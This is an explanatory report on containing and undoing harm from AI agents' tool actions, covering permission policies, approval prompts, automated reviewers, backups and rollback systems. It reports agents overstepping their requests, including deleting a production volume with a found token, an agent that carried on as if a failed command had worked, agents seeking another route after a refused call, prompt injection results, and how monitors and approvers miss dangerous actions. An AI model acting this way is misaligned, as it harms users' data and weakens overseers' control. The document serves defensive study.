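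There are too many combinations of tools to try them all, so PRISM trains a model to predict the result for combinations it hasn't tried. It then groups similar tasks into roles, each with a small set of tools, and assigns a new task to a role from its description alone, before the agent starts. If the choice is uncertain, PRISM grants only the tools that the two most likely roles share and asks the user about the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

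The test set consisted of 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks, AgentDojo, τ-bench and ToolEmu. The baseline was an agent with full access to the tools offered in its session. The last row of the table covers 486 prompt injection cases from AgentDojo, and the other rows cover all three benchmarks:

| | Full access | Progent | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available, on average | 45.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
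| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| Blast radius | 100% | 33.8% | 15.9% |
| Injection cases with a high-risk action | 58.2% | 20.5% | 6.1% |

PRISM cut the blast radius to 15.9% of its size under full access, and its task completion rate was 1.2 percentage points lower, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The comparison with Progent is less reliable because Luo and colleagues wrote Progent's policies, and developers with more experience of it might have written better ones. The results also come from simulated systems and from models released in 2024. PRISM did worst on ToolEmu, which had the most tools and the highest share of risky ones, completing 71.3% of tasks with a blast radius of 23.6%.

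Luo and colleagues label some tools as high-risk and work out which tools can pass data or credentials to which others. They use "blast radius" in an unusual sense, to mean the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from the worst available starting point. This measure counts tools rather than records, so the retailer's delete tool would count once whether the agent could delete one customer record or 10,000.

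PRISM also doesn't check the arguments passed to tools. A clean-up role at the retailer would have to include the delete tool, so all 600 deletions would go through. In the AgentDojo test, the attacks that still worked were mostly in tasks that required write access. Removing tools protects best against actions outside the task, but the retailer's deletions were within it.

### When the policy itself is wrong

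A model that writes a policy can misread a request just as an agent can. Given Anthropic's ambiguous request about deleting emails, it might write a policy that allows all 1,060 deletions instead of the 40 the user wanted, and the monitor would not block the extra deletions. Using a separate model to write the policy doesn't help much if it misreads the request the same way the agent does.

Zhu and Wang say their system guarantees that a mistaken interpretation can't extend the agent's rights beyond what the company had already granted, though it can fail to narrow them. In their end-to-end trials, the agents completed no unsafe actions. The system did accept proposals that went beyond the request, at rates between 9% and 27%, but it held all of them as drafts. A stricter version accepted no such proposals, but the agents completed substantially less useful work.

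A policy that is too narrow stops legitimate work. On one benchmark, ToolFence completed 44.3% of tasks under attack, compared with 40.1% for the unprotected agent. Without its second model, which can add missing capabilities to the policy, ToolFence completed only 35.8%. The ability to extend the policy therefore makes ToolFence practical, but attackers can also exploit it. Li and colleagues found that an attacker can make a harmful step look necessary to the task, and the reviewing model may then approve too much.

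Fixed rules about what a session may combine have a similar problem. One rule that Parkinson and colleagues use forbids a session from combining all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send or change things outside. The retailer's agent combines them whenever it reads a customer's message, looks up her order and replies. Under this rule, either the owner would have to approve an exception for each reply, or the retailer would have to split the work between sessions so that private data couldn't pass freely between them.

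A harder problem is that a permission check can't establish whether the agent's belief about the data is true. The manager's request for a clean-up names no customers, so a ToolFence policy would have to take the customer numbers from the search results. The father and the son both appear there, so the policy would allow the agent to delete either record. A more specific policy, such as one that allows deletion only where two records share a name and address, would repeat the agent's mistake. Comparing dates of birth might have caught the error, but only if the retailer records them and somebody thinks to compare them.

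All five calls that got past ToolFence's full set of checks came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. The number came from the right source, and the monitor had no way to tell that it was not the landlord's.

Despite these objections, even a wrong policy limits the damage if it is narrow. The manager had asked the agent only to delete the duplicates, so a policy could have allowed only searches and deletions. That policy would have prevented 32 of the agent's 62 wrong writes, including every wrong email, the only kind of mistake that nobody could undo. It would also have delayed 570 correct notices and 10 correct refunds, but staff could have sent those later, after checking the list of deleted customers. The protection seems worth the delay for a clean-up that nobody needs finished within the hour.

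This limit applies only to calls that pass through the check. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume by sending a request with a token it had found, and a monitor that checked only the names of official tools could easily have missed the deletion. Parkinson and colleagues consider complete coverage the most demanding assumption in their proposal, because a forgotten credential gives an agent authority that no policy accounts for. The retailer would therefore still need to restrict the agent's database account and tokens, however carefully it wrote a policy for each task.

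## Checking an action before it runs

A permission policy can't be used to distinguish a father's record from his son's, but a person who compares them might notice the difference. Checking an action before it runs allows that comparison while the data is still intact. A rule takes milliseconds and needs nobody's attention, whereas approval by two people can delay a task by a day. With 1,212 writes in the retailer's clean-up, the time and attention each check requires largely determine which checks people will carry out properly.

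### Rules, dry runs and drafts

Automatic rules on a call's arguments cost the least. A rule can check the call's format and compare the call with the data it would change. For example, the retailer's service could refuse to delete a customer unless a matching record would remain. It could also send the call to an employee if both records have recent orders. Running such a rule 600 times costs almost nothing, but the rule catches only problems an engineer foresaw.

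A dry run lists what an action would change without changing it. For a deletion, the service can run a search with the same condition and return the records it finds. The account used for the dry run should have no write access, because a command meant as a preview can still change data. The Prisma command that emptied a developer's database in July 2026, for example, was meant only to compare two structures.

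The retailer's dry run would list 600 records, more than most people would read with care. An employee could instead check 50 of them, chosen at random. The chance that all 50 are real duplicates is

*570/600 × 569/599 × … × 521/551 ≈ 0.069*

Each fraction is the chance that the next record is a real duplicate, given that all the earlier ones were. The sample therefore has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.069) of including at least one of the 30 wrong deletions.

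This only helps if the employee recognises the mistake, and the records of a father and son with the same name and address look very much like duplicates. If she recognises each wrong deletion only half the time, her chance of spotting at least one falls to about 73%. She would probably do better if the list showed each record next to the one the agent would keep, with both order histories.

If she only crosses out the wrong deletions she finds, most of the 30 will still go ahead. A single wrong record should stop the whole batch until someone has corrected the condition.

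Her approval should also apply to a fixed list of records. If the agent searches again after she approves, it may delete records that nobody checked. The service should store the 600 customer numbers and skip any record that has changed since the dry run.

An agent can sometimes finish its work without putting it into effect, so a reviewer can check the actual result instead of a description of it. For example, the agent can leave an email as a draft, or put code changes on a branch, a separate line of versions that engineers merge into the main one when they are satisfied. Some databases also offer branches, which let the agent work on a copy.

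In the clean-up, the 600 notices could have stayed as drafts until staff had checked the deletions. A transaction that spans several services can hold back external effects in a similar way. However, a copy of the data goes out of date as people edit the original. The retailer's staff edited 400 customer records in six hours, so merging an old branch of the customer table could overwrite some of their work.

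### Reviewing a plan and approving single calls

In plan review, the agent describes what it intends to do, and a person accepts or rejects the whole plan. This can take less reading than a dry run, but it needs somebody who understands the task. Anthropic offers a plan mode in Claude Code, which limits the agent to reading and asking questions until it has presented a plan. The retailer's manager might have seen this:

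1. Find customers with the same name and address.
2. Keep one record from each group and delete the rest.
3. Email a notice about each deletion.
4. Refund charges that appear on two accounts.

If the manager had crossed out the last two lines of the plan, which she hadn't asked for, only the 30 wrong deletions would have remained. Those deletions follow from the first line. She might have thought of families who share a name when she read that line, although many managers wouldn't. Anthropic points out that plan review depends on plans being short enough to read. It also depends on software that compares the agent's later calls with the plan, since otherwise the agent can depart from it.

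Approving every write in the clean-up would take 1,212 prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people took an average of 142 seconds to approve 18 actions by a simulated assistant, or about 8 seconds per prompt. At that pace, the retailer's prompts would take about two hours and 40 minutes. The mistake would also be hard to notice, because each prompt covers one customer rather than the condition that selected all 600.

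Refusing a call doesn't always stop an agent from pursuing the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. For example, if an employee refuses a $180 refund, the agent may then request one for $50.

The check that takes the most staff time is approval by a second person, which many companies already require for large payments. The second person shouldn't be the one who gave the agent its instruction, and should see the proposed change itself as well as the colleague's approval. The retailer might require this only for deleting more than 100 customer records at once.

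### What the reviewer has to see

Many approval prompts don't give people enough information to decide whether to allow an action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files partly to uninformative prompts. One example is a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

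A useful prompt shows at least the exact target, the environment, the number of records and the means of undo. For the clean-up, it might look like this:

```
Delete customers
Target:       the 600 records in the attached list
Environment:  production
Records:      600 of 10,000, selected by same name and same address
Undo:         only by the database administrator, from last night's backup
```

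Software should fill in these lines from the dry run and the database connection. If the model writes them, they will contain its mistakes. For example, an agent that has confused production with staging will describe the target as staging. In the PocketOS case, a person might well have quickly approved a prompt showing `volumeDelete` and a long identifier, but probably not one showing that the volume held the live database and its backups.

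*Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends that the prompt show whether users can recover from an action, so that they can tell a deletion with a saved copy from one without.

OWASP suggests building user approval into the tool or the system that it calls. For example, a tool that publishes social media posts would require the user's approval before publishing. If only the harness prompts for approval, a request sent directly to the service never triggers the prompt.

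### How people respond to prompts

Consent fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after approving many harmless ones. The habit is understandable because reading each prompt takes time and rarely changes the answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%, although users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented.

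If the retailer's manager also rejected 3% of prompts, she would reject about 36 of the 1,212. Even if every rejection were correct, 26 of the 62 wrong writes would still go through.

Most commands are safe, and someone may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

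The 13.6% may underestimate how many dangerous commands an employee protecting her company's customers would catch, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and Anthropic used the result to argue for its own automated reviewer. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss. Two reviewers who each caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate, independently of each other, would still catch only about 25% between them (1 − 0.864²).

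Yan's participants did considerably better. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. It was probably easier for them to stay alert because they saw few prompts, the prompts were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were objectionable. Even so, 12 of the 34 people in this group allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

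In another group, a model reviewed the actions first and asked participants about only ten of them, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved 46% of those seven, so asking at the right moments wasn't enough to block them all, at least in a simulation where nobody could lose anything.

People who closely check the code an agent writes don't necessarily check its actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and see more approval prompts.

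Code review may weaken with experience too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient in general. They may have learned, correctly, that some agents were reliable, but the decline in comments suggests they were also looking less closely.

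### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's February 2026 research on agent autonomy gives a more favourable view of experienced users. People new to Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as evidence that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. This can work when an agent spends an hour writing code that somebody will test afterwards, but it would not have saved the PocketOS volume, because the agent deleted it in nine seconds.

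An agent can also stop itself. In its letter to NIST, Anthropic reported that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest ones. According to the research behind that figure, Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Another 13% were to clarify vague or incomplete requests.

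A single question from the retailer's agent about what counted as a duplicate could have been more useful than all 1,212 prompts. But the clean-up was a simple task with an ambiguous instruction, so an agent that asks more questions on complex tasks might not have asked. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

### A replay of 2,158 recorded runs

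Because people's attention is limited, it matters which calls trigger a prompt. Waghmare and Sufi compared several rules by applying them to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ²-bench. The simplest read/write rule triggers a prompt before every write. Their session guard uses the R0 to R4 classes, including the stricter rating for calls that could send data out after the agent has read some data.

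The recordings included 949 runs with a planted attack. The attack succeeded in 47 of them, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of those 47.

| | Read/write rule | Session guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks where the rule would have asked before the harmful action | 18 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Prompts in 1,209 runs without an attack | 1,895 | 1,904 |

All 11 extra cases depend on how web reading is classified. The read/write rule allows an agent to open a web page because that looks like a read. The guard treats it as a possible disclosure because the web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. When Waghmare and Sufi classed it as an ordinary read instead, the guard's result dropped to 18 of 29. The experiment therefore mainly supports checking web requests after an agent has read private data, which seems worth nine extra prompts in 1,209 runs.

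Both rules would still produce many prompts. Of the 770 attack-free runs in which the agent completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a prompt under the guard, and 118 under the read/write rule. Prompting only for high-severity actions would have cut the number of prompts to 1,087 but caught just nine of the 29 attacks.

A replay can't show how much harm a rule would prevent, because nobody answers the prompts and each recording continues unchanged. A real user might approve the harmful action. If users refused 13.6% of prompts, as the testers did, 29 prompts would stop about four attacks. A refusal would also change the rest of the run, since the agent might give up, ask for help or find another way to do the same thing.

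### Ask about every consequential action, or ask less often?

OWASP recommends that a person approve every high-impact action before it runs. One good reason is that the person may know things the agent can't, such as that two customers with the same name are related. Approval also makes someone clearly responsible for the decision. If an action is irreversible, reviewing it carefully beforehand is the last chance to prevent the harm. On this view, consent fatigue is a reason to write better approval prompts and ask about fewer trivial actions, but not to stop requiring approval for serious ones.

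Companies that make coding agents increasingly prefer to ask users for approval less often and rely on tighter boundaries. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, here a restricted area of the user's computer, and a separate agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have been asked about all 720.

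Trębacz and colleagues argue that people who get too many permission prompts turn the checks off, which makes them less safe. Some OpenAI employees had allowed every command that begins with `python`, which permits almost anything. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. In 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files, the user had switched on automatic approval. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises developers to start by adjusting the sandbox to cover common safe work.

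Automated reviewers make mistakes too. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The manager's instruction to remove duplicates could easily cause the same error, because it authorises deletions without specifying which ones.

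Cursor uses a similar reviewer, which can open a script to see what it does before deciding. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. These figures show how often the reviewer interrupts people, but they don't measure how much harm it prevents.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor all sell agents that are more valuable when they can run unattended, so some caution about their conclusions is reasonable. But there is also evidence from other sources that people stop reading approval prompts.

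Letting users set their own rules may not solve the problem either. Another group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision, and later blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far.

OWASP's and Anthropic's positions are closer than they first appear. OWASP doesn't ask for approval of harmless actions, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. They disagree mainly about whether to require approval as a general rule. Anthropic opposes requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

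For a coding agent in a sandbox, fewer prompts seem the better choice. The retailer's agent has to work on live records, so its boundary consists of limits such as $50 per refund and three editable columns. Ordinary updates within those limits could run under automatic rules. A clean-up would need an approved plan and a dry run with a sample, and someone could approve the wording and recipients of all 600 notices together. The manager would then make three decisions, each with enough information to justify saying no. If she still approved the condition "same name and same address", the 30 wrong deletions would go ahead, so the retailer also needs to check the results while it can still restore the deleted records.

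## Saving state so that one system can be restored

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people can often judge a result more easily than a proposal. A manager who reads that two customer records have the "same name and same address" may not think of a father and son, but people soon notice when a customer who is expecting a parcel is missing from the records. The GoEx software, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, therefore lets the agent act first, and a person then keeps the result or undoes it.

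For actions that nobody can undo, Patil and colleagues propose "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance how much harm the agent can do. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to her bank account. The software does this crudely, by looking for the name of a service in the user's request and releasing only that service's credentials.

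People approve so many dangerous actions when asked beforehand that checking afterwards is an attractive alternative. Patil and colleagues propose a design for this but don't test whether it helps people catch more mistakes. They also acknowledge that for some work, such as an audit report, checking the process may be better. Deletions are especially hard to check afterwards, because someone who looks through the 9,400 records left after the retailer's clean-up won't see the 30 that are missing.

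### When nobody notices for six hours

Patil and colleagues list delay as an unsolved problem, because people and programs may already have relied on a result before anyone judges it. The retailer must still be able to undo the changes after six hours without affecting the staff's 400 later edits.

GoEx offers two kinds of undo for databases. With "versioning", the software makes the change inside a transaction and waits for the user to confirm or cancel it. The database guarantees that cancelling works, but anyone else who wants to change the same rows may have to wait. This is fine for a minute or two, but not for six hours. Other people also keep seeing the old data until the user confirms, so a customer could have complained about a missing record only after the change could no longer be cancelled.

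Some tools don't allow this kind of undo. When Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool for SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs, the tool made each change permanent before it returned a result, so a later command to cancel had no open transaction to act on.

With "reversal", a language model writes a second operation that should undo the first. Nobody has to wait, but the second operation may not work. GoEx can test it on a miniature database in an isolated container. The model also writes the miniature database, which may therefore lack the detail that makes the second operation fail on the real data.

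*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often a model's undo fails. A model wrote 600 changes to a simulated agent's own settings and tools, each with instructions for reversing it. Of the 478 changes that worked, 197 (41%) failed the reversibility test. The main reason was a lack of suitable commands. A fixed program could reverse only 48 of the 197 with the original recovery commands, but 191 with a larger set. The retailer's agent has the same problem, because it can delete a customer but has no tool for creating one.

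An agent can also be wrong about what it did. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded and destroyed the files one by one by moving them to a folder that didn't exist. When the user asked it to reverse this, it looked for the files in that folder. Vanlightly doubts that an agent this mistaken about what it did should attempt a repair. A copy saved before the first command would have let the user restore the files, whatever the agent believed.

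### How much data and time a company can afford to lose

Companies usually plan for lost data with two targets. The recovery point objective is the largest amount of recent work they are willing to lose, measured in time. The recovery time objective is the longest they are willing to wait until the system works again. If the retailer backs up its database at two each morning and the disk breaks at five in the afternoon, it loses 15 hours of changes. A nightly backup therefore can't meet a recovery point objective of one hour.

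When Crane first wrote about the PocketOS deletion, he faced the loss of three months of data and had already waited more than 30 hours. Few car rental businesses would accept that much data loss or delay. A company that has never practised a restore may not know how much data it would lose, or how long recovery would take, until a real failure.

These targets suit failures that people notice at once, such as a broken disk. They can be misleading when an agent makes a mistake that nobody notices for hours. If the retailer discovers a mistake after six hours, restoring the last copy from before the mistake would also erase six hours of its staff's work, even if it saves every change within five minutes. The retailer therefore needs to know how long mistakes usually go unnoticed and whether it can restore some records without the rest.

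### Keeping old values in the live database

Soft deletion marks a record as deleted without removing it. The retailer's delete tool would enter a date in a column called `deleted_at`, and the retailer's other programs would ignore any row with a date there. An employee could restore a customer by clearing the date, and the customer number and links to past orders would still be there. Railway gives its customers similar protection by waiting 48 hours before it destroys a volume.

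The main drawback of soft deletion is that every query must leave out the marked rows. If an engineer forgets this in one program, the retailer may send offers to people whose records are marked as deleted. Privacy law may also require the retailer to erase some records completely. Soft deletion doesn't help if the agent overwrites a value, or if its account can also run a real `DELETE`.

Restoring a soft-deleted record can fail too. If the rule against duplicate email addresses ignores soft-deleted rows, the agent could still delete C-4471 to free its address for C-4417. Nobody could then restore C-4471 without changing the address on one of the two records.

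A journal of old values lets staff restore overwritten data as well as deleted data. Before a row changes, the database copies the old version into a separate table, with the time and the account responsible. Staff can then tell the agent's changes from their colleagues'. For a service that the company doesn't control, the harness can save the old version instead. Patil and colleagues suggest this for emails that an agent deletes from Gmail.

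A journal adds a second write to every change, and it keeps personal data that the retailer may have promised to erase. It can also miss the largest mistakes. In PostgreSQL, engineers often build a journal from triggers, small programs that run when a row changes. The `TRUNCATE` command empties a whole table without running these row triggers, so the journal would have no record of the lost customers. The journal also needs permissions that prevent the agent's account from editing it.

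Many file stores and document services keep a version history, which lets a user restore an earlier copy of a file. Old versions take up storage, so services often discard them after a while. An agent with permission to delete versions can remove the history along with the file. Each file also has its own history, so restoring a price list but not the catalogue that refers to it may leave the two inconsistent.

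### Snapshots and point-in-time recovery

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. A database snapshot covers all the tables together, so customers and orders match, but it contains nothing that happened afterwards. Point-in-time recovery fills this gap with a log of every later change. Suppose the agent made its first deletion at 11:00. The retailer's administrator could proceed as follows:

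1. Restore the backup from two in the morning to a spare server.
2. Replay the logged changes up to 10:59:59.
3. Copy the missing customers from the spare server into the live database.

The retailer has to store the change log, and replaying a busy day's changes can take hours. Someone also has to find out when the mistake began, which is one use for an audit log. The method fails if the retailer has already deleted that day's change log or kept it on a disk that the agent destroyed.

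PostgreSQL's built-in version restores a whole server, not a single table, so the spare server could go into service without step 3. This would discard everything people had done since 11:00, although it would be quicker.

### Version control and disposable copies

Version control systems such as Git save the state of a folder whenever someone commits it, and they work well for code and other text. They don't protect files that nobody has committed, and a Git repository can't track anything outside its folder. GoEx therefore confines the agent's file operations to one folder. Saving many versions of a large folder takes a lot of space, so GoEx can switch to an extension for large files, with a default threshold of 200 MB.

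A copy-on-write sandbox gives the agent its own copy of a system. The copy shares the original's data and stores only the parts that change. If the agent makes unwanted changes, its owner discards the copy.

Restoring a sandbox completely requires the contents of its memory as well as its files, because programs may have been running. *Planarian* (2026) therefore saves both together. Copying only the files and restarting the programs can be slow. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured a restore of this kind at 14.2 seconds. Copying files took only 4% of that time, and restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions took the rest. E2B, a sandbox service that saves files and memory, took about 1.1 seconds to save a state and 0.4 seconds to restore it.

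*Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that restoring a sandbox doesn't undo changes outside it. If an agent has sent an email, restoring the sandbox can erase the local record of it, but the recipient still has the message.

### Backups that the agent cannot reach

PocketOS had backups, but they were on the volume that the agent deleted. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it with any credentials it has or might find by accident. The retailer could keep backups in a separate account whose password is not stored on any of its other systems. The backup program could be allowed to add copies but not remove them, and the storage service could block all deletions for 30 days, even by an administrator.

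This costs more and usually makes restoring slower. It also prevents the retailer from erasing a customer's data from those backups for 30 days, even if she asks. If staff notice a mistake on day 31, the only backups left may be those made after the deletion, which don't contain the missing customers' records.

Backups can also stop working without anybody noticing, as apparently happened at the Swedish television production. A practice restore would reveal this and give the retailer a realistic estimate of its recovery time.

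### Restoring 30 customers without losing 400 edits

Suppose the retailer has a good copy of its database from one second before the first deletion. It can put the whole copy back or take only the records it needs:

| | Restore the whole database | Restore selected records |
|---|---|---|
| 30 customers deleted by mistake | All return | 22 return, 8 need a decision |
| 570 real duplicates | All return | Stay deleted |
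| 400 later edits by staff | Lost | Kept |
| 8 records that staff re-created | Lost | Kept until someone merges them |

Restoring the whole database undoes the 30 wrong deletions but also 400 correct edits, so the retailer could easily end up worse off. A full restore makes more sense when nearly all the data is gone, as at PocketOS, because there is little later work to lose.

For a selective restore, staff must first identify which 30 of the 600 deletions were wrong. A program can then check whether anyone has re-created those customers' records. It should search only records created since 11:00, because each of the 30 shares a name and address with the record that the agent kept. For 22 of them, it finds no new record, so it can restore the old one with its original number and reconnect the customer's orders.

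The other eight customers would have two records each. The old record has the order history, and the new one has the details the customer gave by telephone and perhaps a new order. A sensible default is to keep the old record's number and history and add the newer contact details. But if the telephone numbers differ, a person should decide which to keep, because software can't determine whether the customer changed numbers or an employee mistyped one.

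Sah and colleagues measured the same effect in their simulated agent settings. In each of 300 tasks, they made two changes in turn and then tried to undo only the first. Restoring a full snapshot never succeeded, because it also removed the second change. Restoring only the values that the first change had altered worked in all 300 tasks when the second change was somewhere else, like the 400 edits. When both changes affected the same part of the settings, it worked in 159 of the 300 (53%).

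Recovery programs written by a model succeeded in 243 and 131 of the 300 tasks respectively. They never worked where restoring the saved values had failed. A system that can save the old values should probably do so rather than rely on a model to work out how to undo the change later.

Neither kind of restore takes back the 600 emails or the 12 refunds, which need compensation in other services.

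### Experiments with files, Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi tested how three ways of restoring a text file affect work done after an agent's edit. The first always puts back the saved file. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the file as it was before the agent's edit, after it and now, and tries to remove only that edit.

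They tried each method in four situations with four versions of a file, which makes 48 observations. In one situation, the software couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it withheld the agent's edit in all 12 cases. The table shows the other 36, and all four files gave the same result in every cell:

| After the agent's edit | Saved file put back | Put back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
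| Nobody edits the file | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later edit lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later edit lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

The merge is the most useful method here, but it isn't necessarily safe for every kind of file. Two edits to separate paragraphs of a contract could contradict each other even though the merge succeeds.

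Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools for Git and SQLite in 16 scenarios, each with two text samples. A "soft reset", Git's usual way of undoing a commit while keeping the files, worked for ordinary commits but failed when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge. During a merge, Git stores a record of which branch it is joining. The reset restored the files and the branch's position but not this record, so the next commit would not have recorded that the branches had been joined.

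The reset also went wrong when a colleague had added a commit after the agent's. The command removed the colleague's commit, because it was now the most recent on the branch, and left the agent's in place. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this, but if it wasn't, a person had to undo the agent's commit.

Deleting a newly created table in SQLite doesn't always restore the database to exactly its earlier state. When the table numbered its rows automatically, deleting it left behind an empty internal table that SQLite uses to keep count, though this looks harmless.

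The result was more worrying in a test where someone added a row to the new table before the undo. The undo deleted the table and that row with it, yet the database then matched its original state perfectly. A company that tests its undo only by comparing the database before and after would count this as a success, so it should also test whether work done in between survives.

For changed values, a conditional update worked well. Suppose the agent put the new address of customer C-4417 into the record of C-4471. The undo would be:

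```sql
UPDATE customers
SET    email = 'old.address@example.com'
WHERE  id = 'C-4471'
AND    email = 'new.address@example.com';
```

The last line makes the command apply only if the agent's value is still there, so it changes nothing if an employee has already corrected the address. In the experiment, this method restored the old value when someone had edited a different row and made no change when someone had edited the same row.

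The researchers chose these cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in practice. The later edits all happened one after another, so nobody tested what happens if an employee saves a record while the undo is running.

### Rewinding the agent with its files

After a restore, the agent's conversation may no longer match the agent's environment. If the agent wrote a list of duplicates to a file and someone restores the folder to its state before that, the conversation still shows the file as existing. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) deals with this by saving the conversation and the files together each time the model makes a decision.

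The agent has two extra tools, one that lists the checkpoints and one that returns to a chosen checkpoint. When the agent goes back, it writes a note about what it tried and why that failed. The software restores the files and the conversation to the same moment, then adds the note. It rebuilds the conversation from a log without repeating the tool calls, so a message sent before the checkpoint doesn't go out again.

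In one test, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, six of which were damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. The agent then rewound the system to just before that command, which kept its finished repairs, and ran the command again with the right setting. When it did not rewind, the agent made new damaged files that didn't match the originals. An agent that started from scratch after each failure got the originals back but lost its repairs every time, and never finished in 26 restarts.

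Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks that they had adapted from existing benchmarks. With GPT-5.4, it raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Starting over with notes on earlier failures reached 78.0%, so the gain over the best alternative was about 10 percentage points. They also removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
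| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the conversation but not the files was worse than never returning to an earlier state, probably because the agent then had outdated information about its own folder. Without the note, the agent could easily repeat the mistake.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (September 2026), Yu, Yao and colleagues focus more on when to go back and what to remember. In their system, Rollback-Induced Reflection, the agent can ask to go back, but a separate model call reviews the request first. By default, the same reviewer also checks the work every four to eight steps, in case the agent hasn't noticed that it is stuck. If the reviewer decides to go back, another step looks for the latest checkpoint before the problem began, so that as little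 good work as possible is lost.

The memory kept after a restore contains the goal, facts about how the environment works, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which the restore may have changed. For example, "The search tool also returns closed accounts" is still true after a restore, but "the list of duplicates is saved" may not be.

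Yu and colleagues tested this with three models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. For each model, the system's average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. With DeepSeek-V3, the system completed 76.8% of the science tasks. It completed 70.5% when it only kept the notes and 69.4% when it only restored the state. Yu and colleagues describe AgentRewind as the most similar work but didn't include it in the comparison.

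### Finishing a task and limiting damage are different aims

Both systems exist mainly to help agents finish long tasks, and both studies measure success by how many tasks the agents complete. Neither study measures how much data the agents damaged or how much of that damage remained. In one of AgentRewind's comparisons, a second model blocked actions it classified as unsafe, and GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 34.1%. This is a poor result by the study's measure, but the study doesn't report whether the blocked actions would have done harm.

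AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder. It doesn't undo network requests or calls to other services. If the retailer's agent issued a refund and then returned to an earlier checkpoint, the customer would keep the money, but the restored conversation would contain no record of the refund. The agent might well issue the refund again unless it had recorded the first one in the note.

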